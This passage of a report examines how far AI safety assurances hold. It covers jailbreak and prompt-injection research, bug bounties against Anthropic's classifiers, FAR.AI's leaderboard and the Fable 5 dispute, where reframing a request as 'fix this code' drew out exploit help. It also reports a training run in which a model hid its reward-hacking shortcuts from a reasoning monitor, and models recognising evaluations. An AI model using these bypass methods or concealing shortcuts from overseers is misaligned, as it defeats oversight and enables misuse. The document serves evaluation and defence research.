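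Language has no equally useful measure of a small change. Adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, and a translation can change every word while preserving it. Certificates for text therefore cover particular kinds of edits. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes a defense against attackers who add a string of gibberish to the end of a harmful request. The procedure deletes the last token (a word or piece of a word), then the last two, and so on up to a set limit. It runs a filter on every shortened version and blocks the request if the filter flags any of them. If the gibberish is no longer than the limit, one of those versions is the original request, so the attack fails if the filter catches that request.

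The proof is sound, but it doesn't cover a reworded request, or one split across several conversations. It also depends on the filter catching the plain request, which someone has to establish by ordinary testing. Covering more kinds of edit quickly increases the computation needed. If the attacker can insert up to three tokens anywhere in a 100-token prompt, the filter has to check about 167,000 versions. An assurance that a chatbot is "provably safe" would need a precise definition of every harmful answer and every permitted attack, and nobody has one for open-ended conversation.

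### Arguments that perfect safeguards are impossible

Several researchers have argued for the opposite conclusion, that some attack must always exist. Their assumptions matter as much as their theorems.

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023), Wolf, Wies and colleagues treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and a badly behaved one, whose weight may be tiny but is not zero. Each sentence in a prompt that is more likely to appear in the bad component's text than in the good one's raises the bad component's weight. If the bad component starts at odds of one in a million and each sentence doubles the odds, the two components are about equally likely after 20 sentences, and the bad one is about a thousand times as likely as the good one after 30. Training that makes bad behaviour rarer without eliminating it only lengthens the prompt an attacker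 needs.

This assumes that the model updates like such a mixture, that the attacker can keep finding suitable sentences, and that the prompt can be long enough. The theorem also covers only the model, so it doesn't account for a classifier that blocks the prompt halfway through.

Two papers give separate reasons why a filter can miss harmful content. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, observe that a user can ask a model to write its answer in a code that the user knows how to reverse. If the model is capable enough to follow the coding instructions, a filter that doesn't know the code can't tell what the answer means. A user can also split the task across separate conversations, which works if the filter can't connect them. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models an attacker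 can disguise harmful prompts so well that no efficient filter can distinguish them from innocent ones. Roughly, the attacker locks the request inside a puzzle that the model has enough computing power to solve but the filter doesn't. The proof relies on standard kinds of cryptographic assumptions and on the filter being weaker than the model.

A developer can avoid all of these results by giving up usefulness. A filter that blocks every message is perfectly safe, and one that blocks everything it can't read stops many encoded attacks but also blocks some legitimate programming work. For systems that remain generally useful, the theorems are good reasons to disbelieve an unqualified guarantee, but they don't establish how long an attacker would need to find an attack. They are compatible with safeguards that fail in six hours and with safeguards that hold for ten years, so it takes experiments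 to find out how strong a particular defence is.

### Whether the test measures what the assurance claims

A precise test can still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about the quality it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) drew on 29 expert reviewers to examine the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule) from leading research conferences.

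About 78% of the benchmarks came with a definition of what they measured. Nearly half of those definitions were contested, and Bean and colleagues give "harmlessness" as an example from alignment benchmarks. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 53% came with evidence that they measured what their creators intended. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so for most benchmarks a reader can't tell whether one model's small lead was more than luck.

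When two reviewers assessed the same paper, they agreed only moderately, so these percentages are approximate. The benchmarks also came from academic conferences up to 2024. Developers' internal safety tests may be better or worse, but they can easily have the same problem. If a developer scores an answer as safe whenever it contains a refusal phrase, a model that apologises and then gives the harmful instructions will pass. The claim "Refuses 99% of harmful requests" would then report the score accurately but understate the danger.

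A measure can also stop working when training acts on it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an accidental case at Google. Models in training sometimes take shortcuts to get a reward without doing the task properly. In one run, a penalty for shortcuts also affected the reasoning that the model wrote out before answering. Over the course of training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in that reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

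If those signs track real shortcuts, then for every 1,000 shortcuts the model took at the start of the run, it took about 1,260 at the end, and the number its reasoning didn't mention rose from 112 to about 459. Anyone who monitored only the model's reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. This was a small run that produced no released model, so it shows what can happen but not how often.

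Models can also recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was under evaluation. The news site Forkast reported that Apollo Research found such signs in 41.1% of samples from the earlier GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort.

Whether a model recognises a test matters more for claims about how it behaves when nobody is checking than for jailbreak tests, since working instructions for a weapon are dangerous either way. A model that recognises a test might behave just as it would otherwise, but the tester can't assume so. Suppose a model passes 1,000 trials but shows signs of recognising the test in 411 of them. Counting only the other 589 raises the upper bound on its failure rate from 0.3% to 0.5%. Even that bound is probably too low, because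 a model can recognise a test without writing that it has, and the tests that are easiest to recognise may be the ones that offer a tempting chance to misbehave.

Running more trials of the same kind doesn't fix this. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, it can pass a million recognisable tests and still fail in ordinary use. Test designers have to make the trials harder to distinguish from real work, for example by building them from records of earlier use. Jones and colleagues also recommend using such records, but their aim is to keep test queries similar to the ones a model will receive after release.

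## Experiments that attacked defences announced as robust

A direct way to check whether a defence is robust is to have other people attack it. Researchers have done this systematically since about 2017, first with programs that label images and later with language models. Most of the defences they attacked failed, including many that had looked almost perfect in their inventors' own tests.

### Defences for image classifiers

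An adversarial example is an image with changes too small for a person to notice that cause a program to mislabel it. An attacker with a copy of the program can make one by calculating the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the program's output. The attacker shifts the pixels in the direction that most increases the program's error, recalculates the gradient and repeats, often hundreds of times.

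In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner studied nine defences accepted that year by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to be robust against attackers with full access to the program. Seven seemed strong because their gradients were missing, random or otherwise useless, which blocks the usual search for adversarial examples but doesn't remove them. The researchers worked out substitutes for these gradients, then broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly.

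The inventors had missed these weaknesses because their tests were too limited. One group had tried only a single step of the search. Another had tested against a few fixed random settings and dismissed a broader attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues ran the broader attack, and the accuracy of that group's program fell from 32.8% to zero.

A third group reported that its program kept 80% accuracy against attackers who had its gradients, but only 67% against attackers who could use only images built to fool a different program. Extra information shouldn't make an attacker weaker, so the first attack probably wasn't working properly. A better version of that attack cut accuracy to 30%.

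The two remaining defences withstood the attacks. Both involved training the program on adversarial examples, and both had been presented with modest claims. One had a claimed accuracy of about 16% under attack, and Athalye and colleagues measured 15%. The other kept 47% accuracy, and its developers had already checked it for misleading gradients.

Athalye and colleagues urged researchers to make specific, testable claims and to test defences with adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs after the defence is finished, knowing how it works. Researchers largely followed the second recommendation. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that the share of new defences whose inventors had tried adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

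Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and got around all of them. Most of the defences added no robustness. Although the inventors called their tests adaptive, they had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without redesigning it for the new one. The attacks that succeeded were simpler than the ones the inventors had tried and used only well-known tools.

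Neither group of defences was a random sample. Tramèr and colleagues picked theirs to illustrate different ideas, but they did so before knowing which ones they could break, and they reported on every one. They cautioned that the ideas behind the broken defences might still have some merit.

Defending models against adversarial examples remains an unsolved problem. A short review of the field in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) finds that training on adversarial examples still works but scales badly to large models and reduces accuracy on ordinary images.

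### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, repeated the exercise with twelve defences for language models. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, such as an email, to make it act against its user. The team included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Carlini had co-written both earlier studies.

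Most of the team's attacks used a loop in which a program proposed prompts, scored the defended model's responses and revised the most promising prompts. The team also ran a contest in which more than 500 people attacked some of the defences by hand.

The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences, although most of the defences' developers had reported success rates near zero. One defence, which trained the model on known attacks, had let through 2% of the attacks in a standard test set but let through 96% of the new ones. Against two defences that added or rearranged instructions in the prompt, the success rate rose from as low as 1% to above 95%. The attacks succeeded 71% of the time against one separate filter and more than 90% of the time against three others, including Google's commercial product Model Armor.

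The original tests had two main weaknesses, according to Nasr and colleagues. Many used a fixed list of old jailbreaks, and a defence can be trained to block everything on a list but still fail to block new attacks. Others used automated attacks, but with little computing power and without adapting them to the defence. Even good automated attacks missed some that people found. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants together succeeded every time.

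One of the twelve defences relied partly on the attacker not knowing how it worked. Attackers who knew succeeded 95% of the time, and those who didn't still succeeded 76% of the time.

Nasr and colleagues set out to test whether each defence could be broken, not how hard that would be. They therefore assumed the attacker had plenty of computing power and sometimes provided generous feedback, such as a filter's confidence score. Their results refute a general claim that "attacks succeed about 1% of the time", but they are much weaker evidence about how long a criminal would need. Most of the twelve defences were also single research prototypes, while large developers usually combine several safeguards and can watch for suspicious accounts.

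### One developer's defence in three tests

Anthropic has repeatedly paid people to attack its Constitutional Classifiers and published the results. The classifiers learn from examples that a language model writes according to a "constitution", a list of rules about what is allowed and what is forbidden. In the first version, one classifier checked the user's prompt, and another checked the answer as the model wrote it and could stop it partway through.

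*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype. Anthropic's blog post about the same work, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), includes the results of a public demo in February 2025. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor.

| | Prototype | Public demo | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
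| Attackers | 183 active participants | 339 who passed at least one question | Not given |
| Estimated hours | 4,720, announced as "over 3,000" | 3,700 | 1,736 |
| Target questions | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, plus one borderline | None, but one attack answered more than five questions |
| Share of ordinary traffic refused | About 44% | Not given | 0.05% |

#### The prototype

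Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack the prototype, offered up to $15,000 per report and paid out $95,000 in total. They counted 183 people as active, defined as sending at least 15 queries and triggering the classifiers at least three times. They used usage logs to estimate the hours spent attacking, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic's "over 3,000 hours" therefore came from the bottom of the range, which is more cautious than announcements usually are.

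The attackers had to get answers to ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as an unguarded model would give. None of their 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, although nine succeeded on more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unguarded model gave, no report succeeded on more than five.

Whether this amounts to "no universal jailbreak" depends on the definition. Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on the "vast majority" of questions in a domain. In its post, Anthropic counted only attacks that worked on all ten. If answering seven of the ten questions at half the detail were enough, some of those nine reports might qualify. The claim in the paper's abstract is easier to defend, because it covers only attacks that answer "most" questions in detail similar to an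 unguarded model's, and no report met that standard. Sharma and colleagues also thought that many of the high scores came from exploiting the grader, for example with very long answers that happened to mention the right things. If so, the looser count overstates the danger.

One report did seem to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a fault that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer. They excluded it because the classifier itself had worked. That is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but it would be a poor reason to exclude it from an assurance about a product, since dangerous instructions are just as harmful when a bug in the surrounding software lets them through.

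The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a released product. Anthropic then built an updated version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, and tested it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. Of these, 4.4% succeeded, compared with 86% without classifiers. The thousands of hours of human attacks were therefore on the prototype, while the low refusal rate came from the updated version. Anthropic said so in its post, but a reader could easily conclude that a single system had withstood months of attack while adding few refusals, which no test had shown.

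#### The public demo

From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a version that covered only chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak and that another's was borderline, because it involved feeding the model parts of an answer. It paid the four winners $55,000.

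The totals of 339 people and 3,700 hours exclude everyone who did not pass a single question. Including them, 13,960 people spent more than 10,000 hours on the demo. The smaller totals are probably a better measure of skilled effort. But the prototype test used a different, lower standard for counting participants as active, so the hours for the two tests are only roughly comparable.

The demo doesn't strictly refute the claim about the prototype, since the attackers faced a different system. They also had two advantages that real criminals would lack. They could see at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal might have to try the recipe to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have updated them as soon as it spotted a successful attack. The prototype had an advantage too, since it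 was allowed to refuse nearly half of all requests.

The claim of "no universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours" therefore still held for the prototype once the demo ended, but after ten days it was no longer a reliable guide to what attackers could do to classifiers of this kind. Anthropic had warned in the original post that the classifiers might not prevent every universal jailbreak.

#### The successor

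Cunningham and colleagues found two general weaknesses in the older classifiers. Attackers could scatter pieces of a harmful request through innocent material, or have the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that checked only the answer. The successor therefore evaluates each answer together with its question. A detector that uses very little compute monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation and passes suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger classifier.

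In these tests, a "high-risk vulnerability" meant an attack that got the model to answer more than five of the eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Attackers made 695,000 queries to the older system and found 13 such vulnerabilities, four of which got answers to all eight questions. They made 198,000 queries to its successor and found one, after 30 hours of work, which didn't get answers to all eight.

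The two rates are about 1 in 53,000 and 1 in 198,000, which suggests that the successor is nearly four times as strong, but one event is weak evidence. If a test produces one event, and events occur independently at a constant rate, the 95% interval for the expected number runs from about 0.025 to 5.6. Dividing by 198,000 gives a rate between 1 in 7.8 million and 1 in 36,000, a range that includes the older system's rate. If both systems had been equally weak, the chance of finding no more than one of the 14 vulnerabilities in the successor's shorter test would still have been about 15%.

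Even this interval is only a rough guide, because attempts made at about 114 an hour are very unlikely to have been independent. The attackers also learned as they went and differed in skill, and the organisers had changed some of the questions and rewards since the earlier tests. The successor is probably stronger, since it fixes two known weaknesses, but the vulnerability counts don't show by how much.

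Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme made 569,000 queries to an intermediate version without finding a universal jailbreak. That result was accurate, but it mostly reflected who had taken part. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, with considerable effort and automated tools.

The claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak also depends on the definition of "universal". In another footnote, Cunningham and colleagues describe universal jailbreaks as ones that consistently work on "a majority of target queries". The single attack they found in the successor worked on at least six of the eight questions, so it arguably meets that definition. For the claim, however, they counted a jailbreak as universal only if it worked on all eight.

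#### How a later post retold the results

*Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's announcement of the successor system, says the first classifiers "came close" to stopping universal jailbreaks and mentions a bug bounty programme in which someone found one. This appears to merge two tests. By Anthropic's own count, the prototype's bug bounty found no universal jailbreaks, and the one was found in the public demo.

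The retelling makes Anthropic look worse in that respect, since it replaces a clean result with a failure. But it leaves out the four attacks that got the older system to answer every question when Cunningham and colleagues tested their version of it. The post says that further testing had exposed two kinds of weakness, but not how many attacks had succeeded. It also reports that nobody has yet found a universal jailbreak in the new system, without mentioning that experts had broken the version before it.

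The post's comparison of refusal rates also depends on the choice of baseline. It reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% for the original system to 0.05%. But Cunningham and colleagues measured the older system at 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. The 0.38% figure came from a sample of only 5,000 conversations, and Anthropic said at the time that the increase was not statistically significant. Every number in the post has a source, but a reader would need both papers to see that refusals may have fallen much less than the post suggests.

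### How long government testers needed

Developers choose which of their own tests to publish, so results from outsiders are especially valuable. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of testing and covers models released up to October 2025. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and the jailbroken models answered forbidden questions about as accurately as similar models with no safeguards.

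The same report contains some of the best evidence that safeguards have improved. UK AISI tried to get two leading systems, released six months apart, to help with misusing biology. It broke the first system's safeguards in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second's took more than seven hours of expert work, about 40 times as long, and a new kind of attack. The true improvement could be larger, since the testers had presumably become more skilled in the meantime.

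This is still a comparison of two systems, which UK AISI doesn't name. If they come from different developers, some of the difference would reflect how much each company cares about safeguards, not how the field has changed. Biology is also one of the areas that developers defend most heavily. UK AISI usually found jailbreaks much more easily in other areas, and warned that progress "can seem rapid or very muted" depending on the systems and requests examined.

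In data from a public attack contest, UK AISI found that differences in models' capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their robustness. It attributes most of the variation to how much effort developers put into their defences. A company's announcement that a model is its most capable yet is therefore almost no evidence about the model's safeguards.

### What the price of a jailbreak measures

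For its leaderboard, FAR.AI ran the same attacks against several companies' models (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The researchers collected 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,000 random attacks. An experienced red-teamer then put together another 500 by hand. The test covered five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber), with 72 harmful requests in each.

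Timm and colleagues first required an attack to work on at least half of a small sample of requests, and then on at least half of a larger one. They ran the attacks that passed both tests on all 72 requests in the domain and called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75% of them.

In July 2026, the random attacks included 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 500 expert attacks, 385 were universal against Grok and 231 against Gemini. None of the 1,500 attacks was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. F5, a company that sells AI security products, found a similar split in its own ranking, which Fable 5 entered at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom (*AI Insights August 2026*, 2026).

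In FAR.AI's headline figures, finding a universal jailbreak by random search cost about $58 for Grok, $278 for Gemini, and more than $14,000 for the other two models. The first two figures are averages, which Timm and colleagues got by dividing what they spent by the number of jailbreaks they found. They found none for the other two models, so they used the rule of three to calculate $14,000 as a lower bound. That bound mainly reflects how much searching they did, and the real cost could be $15,000 or several million. They report the same bound for Grok and Gemini in biology, where the search also found nothing.

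Timm and colleagues also tried a more careful calculation, which includes the cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable and gives less credit for near-duplicates. The order of the models stayed the same, but the results for Grok changed. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* lists cyber as Grok's weakest domain, at $24. The more careful method puts cyber at $206, the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok failed. So a customer could rely on the ranking of the models, but probably not on the exact prices or on which domain is weakest.

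FAR.AI's announcement is also stronger than its technical report, even though FAR.AI has no product to sell. It says that $58 was enough to develop an attack that drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 "across every domain we tested", but leaves out that Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology. The claim may be literally true, because an attack can draw out some harmful information without reaching the 75% threshold, but most readers would take it to mean more.

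The automatic grader also missed 24% of the successful jailbreaks overall and 33% in biology when Timm and colleagues compared its verdicts with human ones on 600 responses. If it missed a third of successes for every kind of attack, a biological jailbreak that worked on all 72 requests would score about 67%, below the threshold. The misses can't be that evenly spread, because the expert attacks did produce ten universal jailbreaks in biology for the older Grok 4.3. But the zeros in biology are still less reliable than the other results.

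Most importantly, the test used only fixed attacks. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adapt to the target's responses, partly because they cost too much to run at that scale, and acknowledge that such methods can work well against the most robust models. Nasr and colleagues used attacks of this kind to break twelve defences. UK AISI had found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, though FAR.AI found none for GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5's clean result came only weeks after the US government restricted the model over a cybersecurity jailbreak, as AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reported, though Anthropic had dealt with that jailbreak by then.

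The leaderboard is therefore much better at exposing weak safeguards than at certifying strong ones. FAR.AI itself presents the test as a minimum standard, and argues that a model that fails can be broken in ways other companies already know how to prevent. This argument is convincing, and it relies only on failing results.

Rankings like this also go out of date quickly. A later version of F5's ranking, *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, ranks Grok 4.7 third, ahead of Fable 5.1. F5's method differs from FAR.AI's, so this doesn't show that Grok would now pass FAR.AI's test, but it is a reason not to judge a company's current models by a result from July. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a larger effort to standardise such comparisons, followed in October and reports results by system, type of attack and type of harm.

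### How much protection the extra cost provides

These experiments give developers very little basis for calling their safeguards unbreakable, a prediction that has almost always turned out wrong. UK AISI broke every system it tested, and experts broke a version of Anthropic's classifiers that participants in a large bounty programme had not. The successor to that version has no published universal jailbreak by Anthropic's strict definition, but the published testing amounts to less than one person's working year.

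There is also good evidence that jailbreaks now take more effort, at least for the best-defended companies and subjects. How much protection this provides depends on the attacker. Thirty hours, less than a working week, is enough to deter someone acting on impulse but not a well-organised group with an expert. UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its own testers did. But reusing a published jailbreak takes almost no effort, as UK AISI showed when it broke through the first of its two systems in 10 minutes.

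The hours spent on attacks in testing could also understate the difficulty of a real attack, because participants in Anthropic's tests were allowed to trigger the classifiers as often as they liked. None of these experiments measured how quickly a developer's monitoring would detect an unauthorised attacker.

Jailbreaks also used to make the model less competent in many cases, and so less useful to attackers. Cunningham and colleagues tried two on Claude Opus 4, and its score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. Developers shouldn't count on this lasting, because Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which the loss disappears as models become more capable, which matches what OpenAI found with GPT-5.6.

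UK AISI's main argument for safeguards is that making the most capable models hard to misuse for a while gives governments and companies time to prepare, for example by fixing software before attackers can exploit it. How much time depends partly on other developers. UK AISI estimated that the best open models are four to eight months behind the leading closed ones, and anyone who downloads an open model can cheaply remove its refusal training and switch off its filters. Even a safeguard that nobody ever breaks may therefore delay a particular kind of misuse by less than a year.

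## The Claude Fable 5 dispute of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026, and shut it down that Friday night, after the US government barred foreign nationals from using it. The government was acting on a report that Amazon researchers had found a way past the model's safeguards. The government had never used export controls to restrict an AI model, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS. The case is unusually well documented because Anthropic published statements before, during and after the dispute, and an outside expert read the Amazon report and described it.

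### From launch to shutdown

Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected cybersecurity defenders and infrastructure providers. The model is very good at finding software flaws and writing exploits, the programs that take advantage of them. Fable's classifiers were meant to keep the public from using those skills. When they flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic wrote in the launch post that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

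Shortly after the launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5 and posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported the company's response that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic did not consider this a real jailbreak because Pliny had persuaded the model to answer questions it would normally refuse but had not bypassed the separate classifiers.

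That is a narrow use of the word. In a post three weeks later, Anthropic counted training the model to refuse as one of its safeguards, so Pliny probably did find a jailbreak in the usual sense, though perhaps a harmless one. The only evidence that some answers came from another model is Anthropic's own statement, since it holds the usage records.

The Amazon report had much larger consequences. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, Amazon called administration officials on the night of Thursday, June 11, and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details.

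The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from using either model, and this included Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone by about 10 p.m.

On June 26 the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

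### How the assurances changed

Anthropic described Fable 5's safety in three posts during those weeks. The last of them was Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

| | June 9, launch post | June 12, statement | June 30, redeployment post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall safety | "made safe for general use" | Risks "comparable to the risks of existing models" | Safeguards "to make it safer for general use" |
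| Universal jailbreaks | None in over 1,000 hours of an outside bug bounty, and none by outside red teams "on long-form agentic tasks so far" | "No testers have yet been able to find a universal jailbreak" | None discovered "at the time of writing" |
| UK AISI | Had "made progress towards one" | Named as a tester, with no mention of its progress | Not mentioned |
| Limits | Complete prevention "likely impossible" | Someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually | Full robustness "probably impossible" |

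The launch post was more carefully qualified than most. Anthropic disclosed the UK AISI result in the same paragraph as the 1,000 hours, and said it aimed to make jailbreaks slow and costly enough to detect before anyone could use them at scale. But the post left out several results from the system card, which SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* summarised. The 1,000 hours were an estimate covering about 100,000 attempts. Those attempts produced two jailbreaks for specific tasks, which Anthropic described as simpler and more dual-use (useful to both attackers and defenders).

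Another firm, Trajectory Labs, had got the system to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser after five days of work. It tested an earlier version of the safeguards, attached to Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5, so this is weaker evidence about the released product. Another company, 10a Labs, tried for 20 hours to create ransomware and failed. That result is favourable, but it is also weaker evidence because 10a Labs tested Fable's safeguards on Opus 4.8 too.

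UK AISI tested the final launch version and within a few hours had a jailbreak that worked on single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two days it had extended the method to malicious tasks in which the model uses software tools over several steps, though it had not completed a long attack. UK AISI warned that these were interim results from a compressed testing period and that the time it took was not comparable with the times from its tests of other models. The results therefore can't show whether Fable 5 was harder to break than GPT-5.5, which had lasted six hours.

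An outside tester whom Anthropic did not name also attacked the final version, using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. The tester got no harmful answers to single requests about planning attacks, developing exploits or evading defences. UK AISI used a new method and got answers to similar requests within a few hours. This fits what Nasr and colleagues had found about known and new attacks.

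Anthropic dropped two qualifications in its June 12 statement. At launch three days earlier, it had limited its claim about outside red teams to long tasks and had mentioned UK AISI's progress. In the statement, it wrote that no testers had found a universal jailbreak, a few lines after naming UK AISI as one of the testers. This may still be literally true, because Anthropic defined a universal jailbreak there as one that unblocks "a wide range of cyber capabilities", and UK AISI's method may not have been broad enough to qualify. But someone who read only the statement would assume that UK AISI had found little. Anthropic wrote it within hours of receiving the order, so haste may explain the omissions.

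It also cited users' complaints about overly broad safeguards as a sign of strength, but this is weak evidence because a filter can block many harmless requests and still miss harmful ones. Matt Suiche, a security researcher, said that even asking Fable 5 to "write secure code" set off its safeguards. The Amazon researchers got past the safeguards with "fix this code".

CyberScoop's coverage lost further detail by attributing the 1,000 hours to internal and external red teams. Anthropic had used that figure only for the external bug bounty, and on June 12 it gave the total for all testers as "thousands of hours".

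By June 30, Anthropic was describing the original release with the phrase "to make it safer" instead of "made safe". The new wording states a purpose and a comparison rather than a result. Anthropic didn't draw attention to the change, which may only reflect a different writer's choice, but the later wording is much easier to defend. But another revision, on June 25, strengthened a claim. Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card's summary of alignment risk, the danger from the model's own misbehaviour, from "low" to "very low" to match a later section.

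### What the Amazon researchers did

The fullest public description is Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, by the company's founder, Katie Moussouris, who has designed bug bounties for Microsoft and the Pentagon. The researchers collected open-source code with publicly known flaws and wrote new code with deliberate flaws. Fable 5 refused when they asked it to "review the code for security issues", but complied when they then asked it to "fix this code". Through a series of manual steps, they turned the output into scripts that tested whether the fixes worked.

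Moussouris argued that this was not a bypass. Defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and a model that couldn't help with this would be much less useful to them. She thought nobody could remove this ability without making the model worse at defence.

Anthropic added on June 30 that, in one case, Fable 5 had produced code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit a flaw. This may be one of the test scripts that Moussouris described. A good way to check a repair is to try the attack it should stop, so a defender's test can also work as an exploit.

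Moussouris is a well-qualified witness, but she saw the report because Anthropic asked her to review it (Fortune, 2026). She said Anthropic was not paying her, according to a passage from *The Atlantic* quoted by Willison (2026). She also has a tie to the other side of the dispute, since she sits on an advisory committee at the Commerce Department, which issued the order she was criticising.

Dozens of other experts signed an open letter on June 15, which said the government had acted "without any real risk to justify it". Moussouris wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report. The others could judge the harm to defenders who had lost the model, but they had to take the report's contents on trust, so their support adds less than it would if they had read it.

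### Which claims the finding refuted

The Amazon finding does not contradict the bug-bounty claim, which covers only what the bounty's own testers found. At least on the published accounts, it also does not contradict the broader claim that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, because the technique elicited only one kind of help.

Anthropic had also written at launch that its classifiers "prevent Fable from making any progress" on offensive cyber tasks. In the caption of the accompanying graph, Anthropic explained that nobody in the tests had tried to evade the safeguards. Amazon's researchers did try, so their success doesn't refute this claim either, though a reader who missed the caption would reasonably have thought it did.

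"Made safe for general use" is harder to judge. If "safe" means that attackers gain nothing important from the model, refuting the claim would require evidence that Amazon's technique gave them something they couldn't easily get elsewhere. Anthropic tested this by trying to reproduce the results with weaker models. It reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, among others, could find the same flaws, and that all eight models it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration. Because Anthropic named the models, outsiders could in principle check its findings, but they would also need the code from Amazon's report. Moussouris agreed that other leading models would find the same flaws.

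If "safe" means that the safeguards stop what Anthropic designed them to stop, the finding somewhat weakened the claim that Fable 5 was safe. Anthropic published a list of intended blocks after the model's return. It classed fixing "simple or already identified vulnerabilities" as a harmless use to allow and developing exploits as a high-risk use to block. Most of what Amazon obtained therefore seems to have been permitted, but the exploit demonstration probably was not. Anthropic called the behaviour a borderline case that involved only routine defensive work.

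Anthropic's weakest statement came after the finding. On June 12 it said it had seen a demonstration in which the technique identified "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". It didn't mention any exploit code until June 30. If Moussouris is right that the researchers planted some of the flaws in new code, "previously known" did not accurately describe everything in the report, though the demonstration Anthropic saw that Friday may have covered only part of it.

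### The government's case

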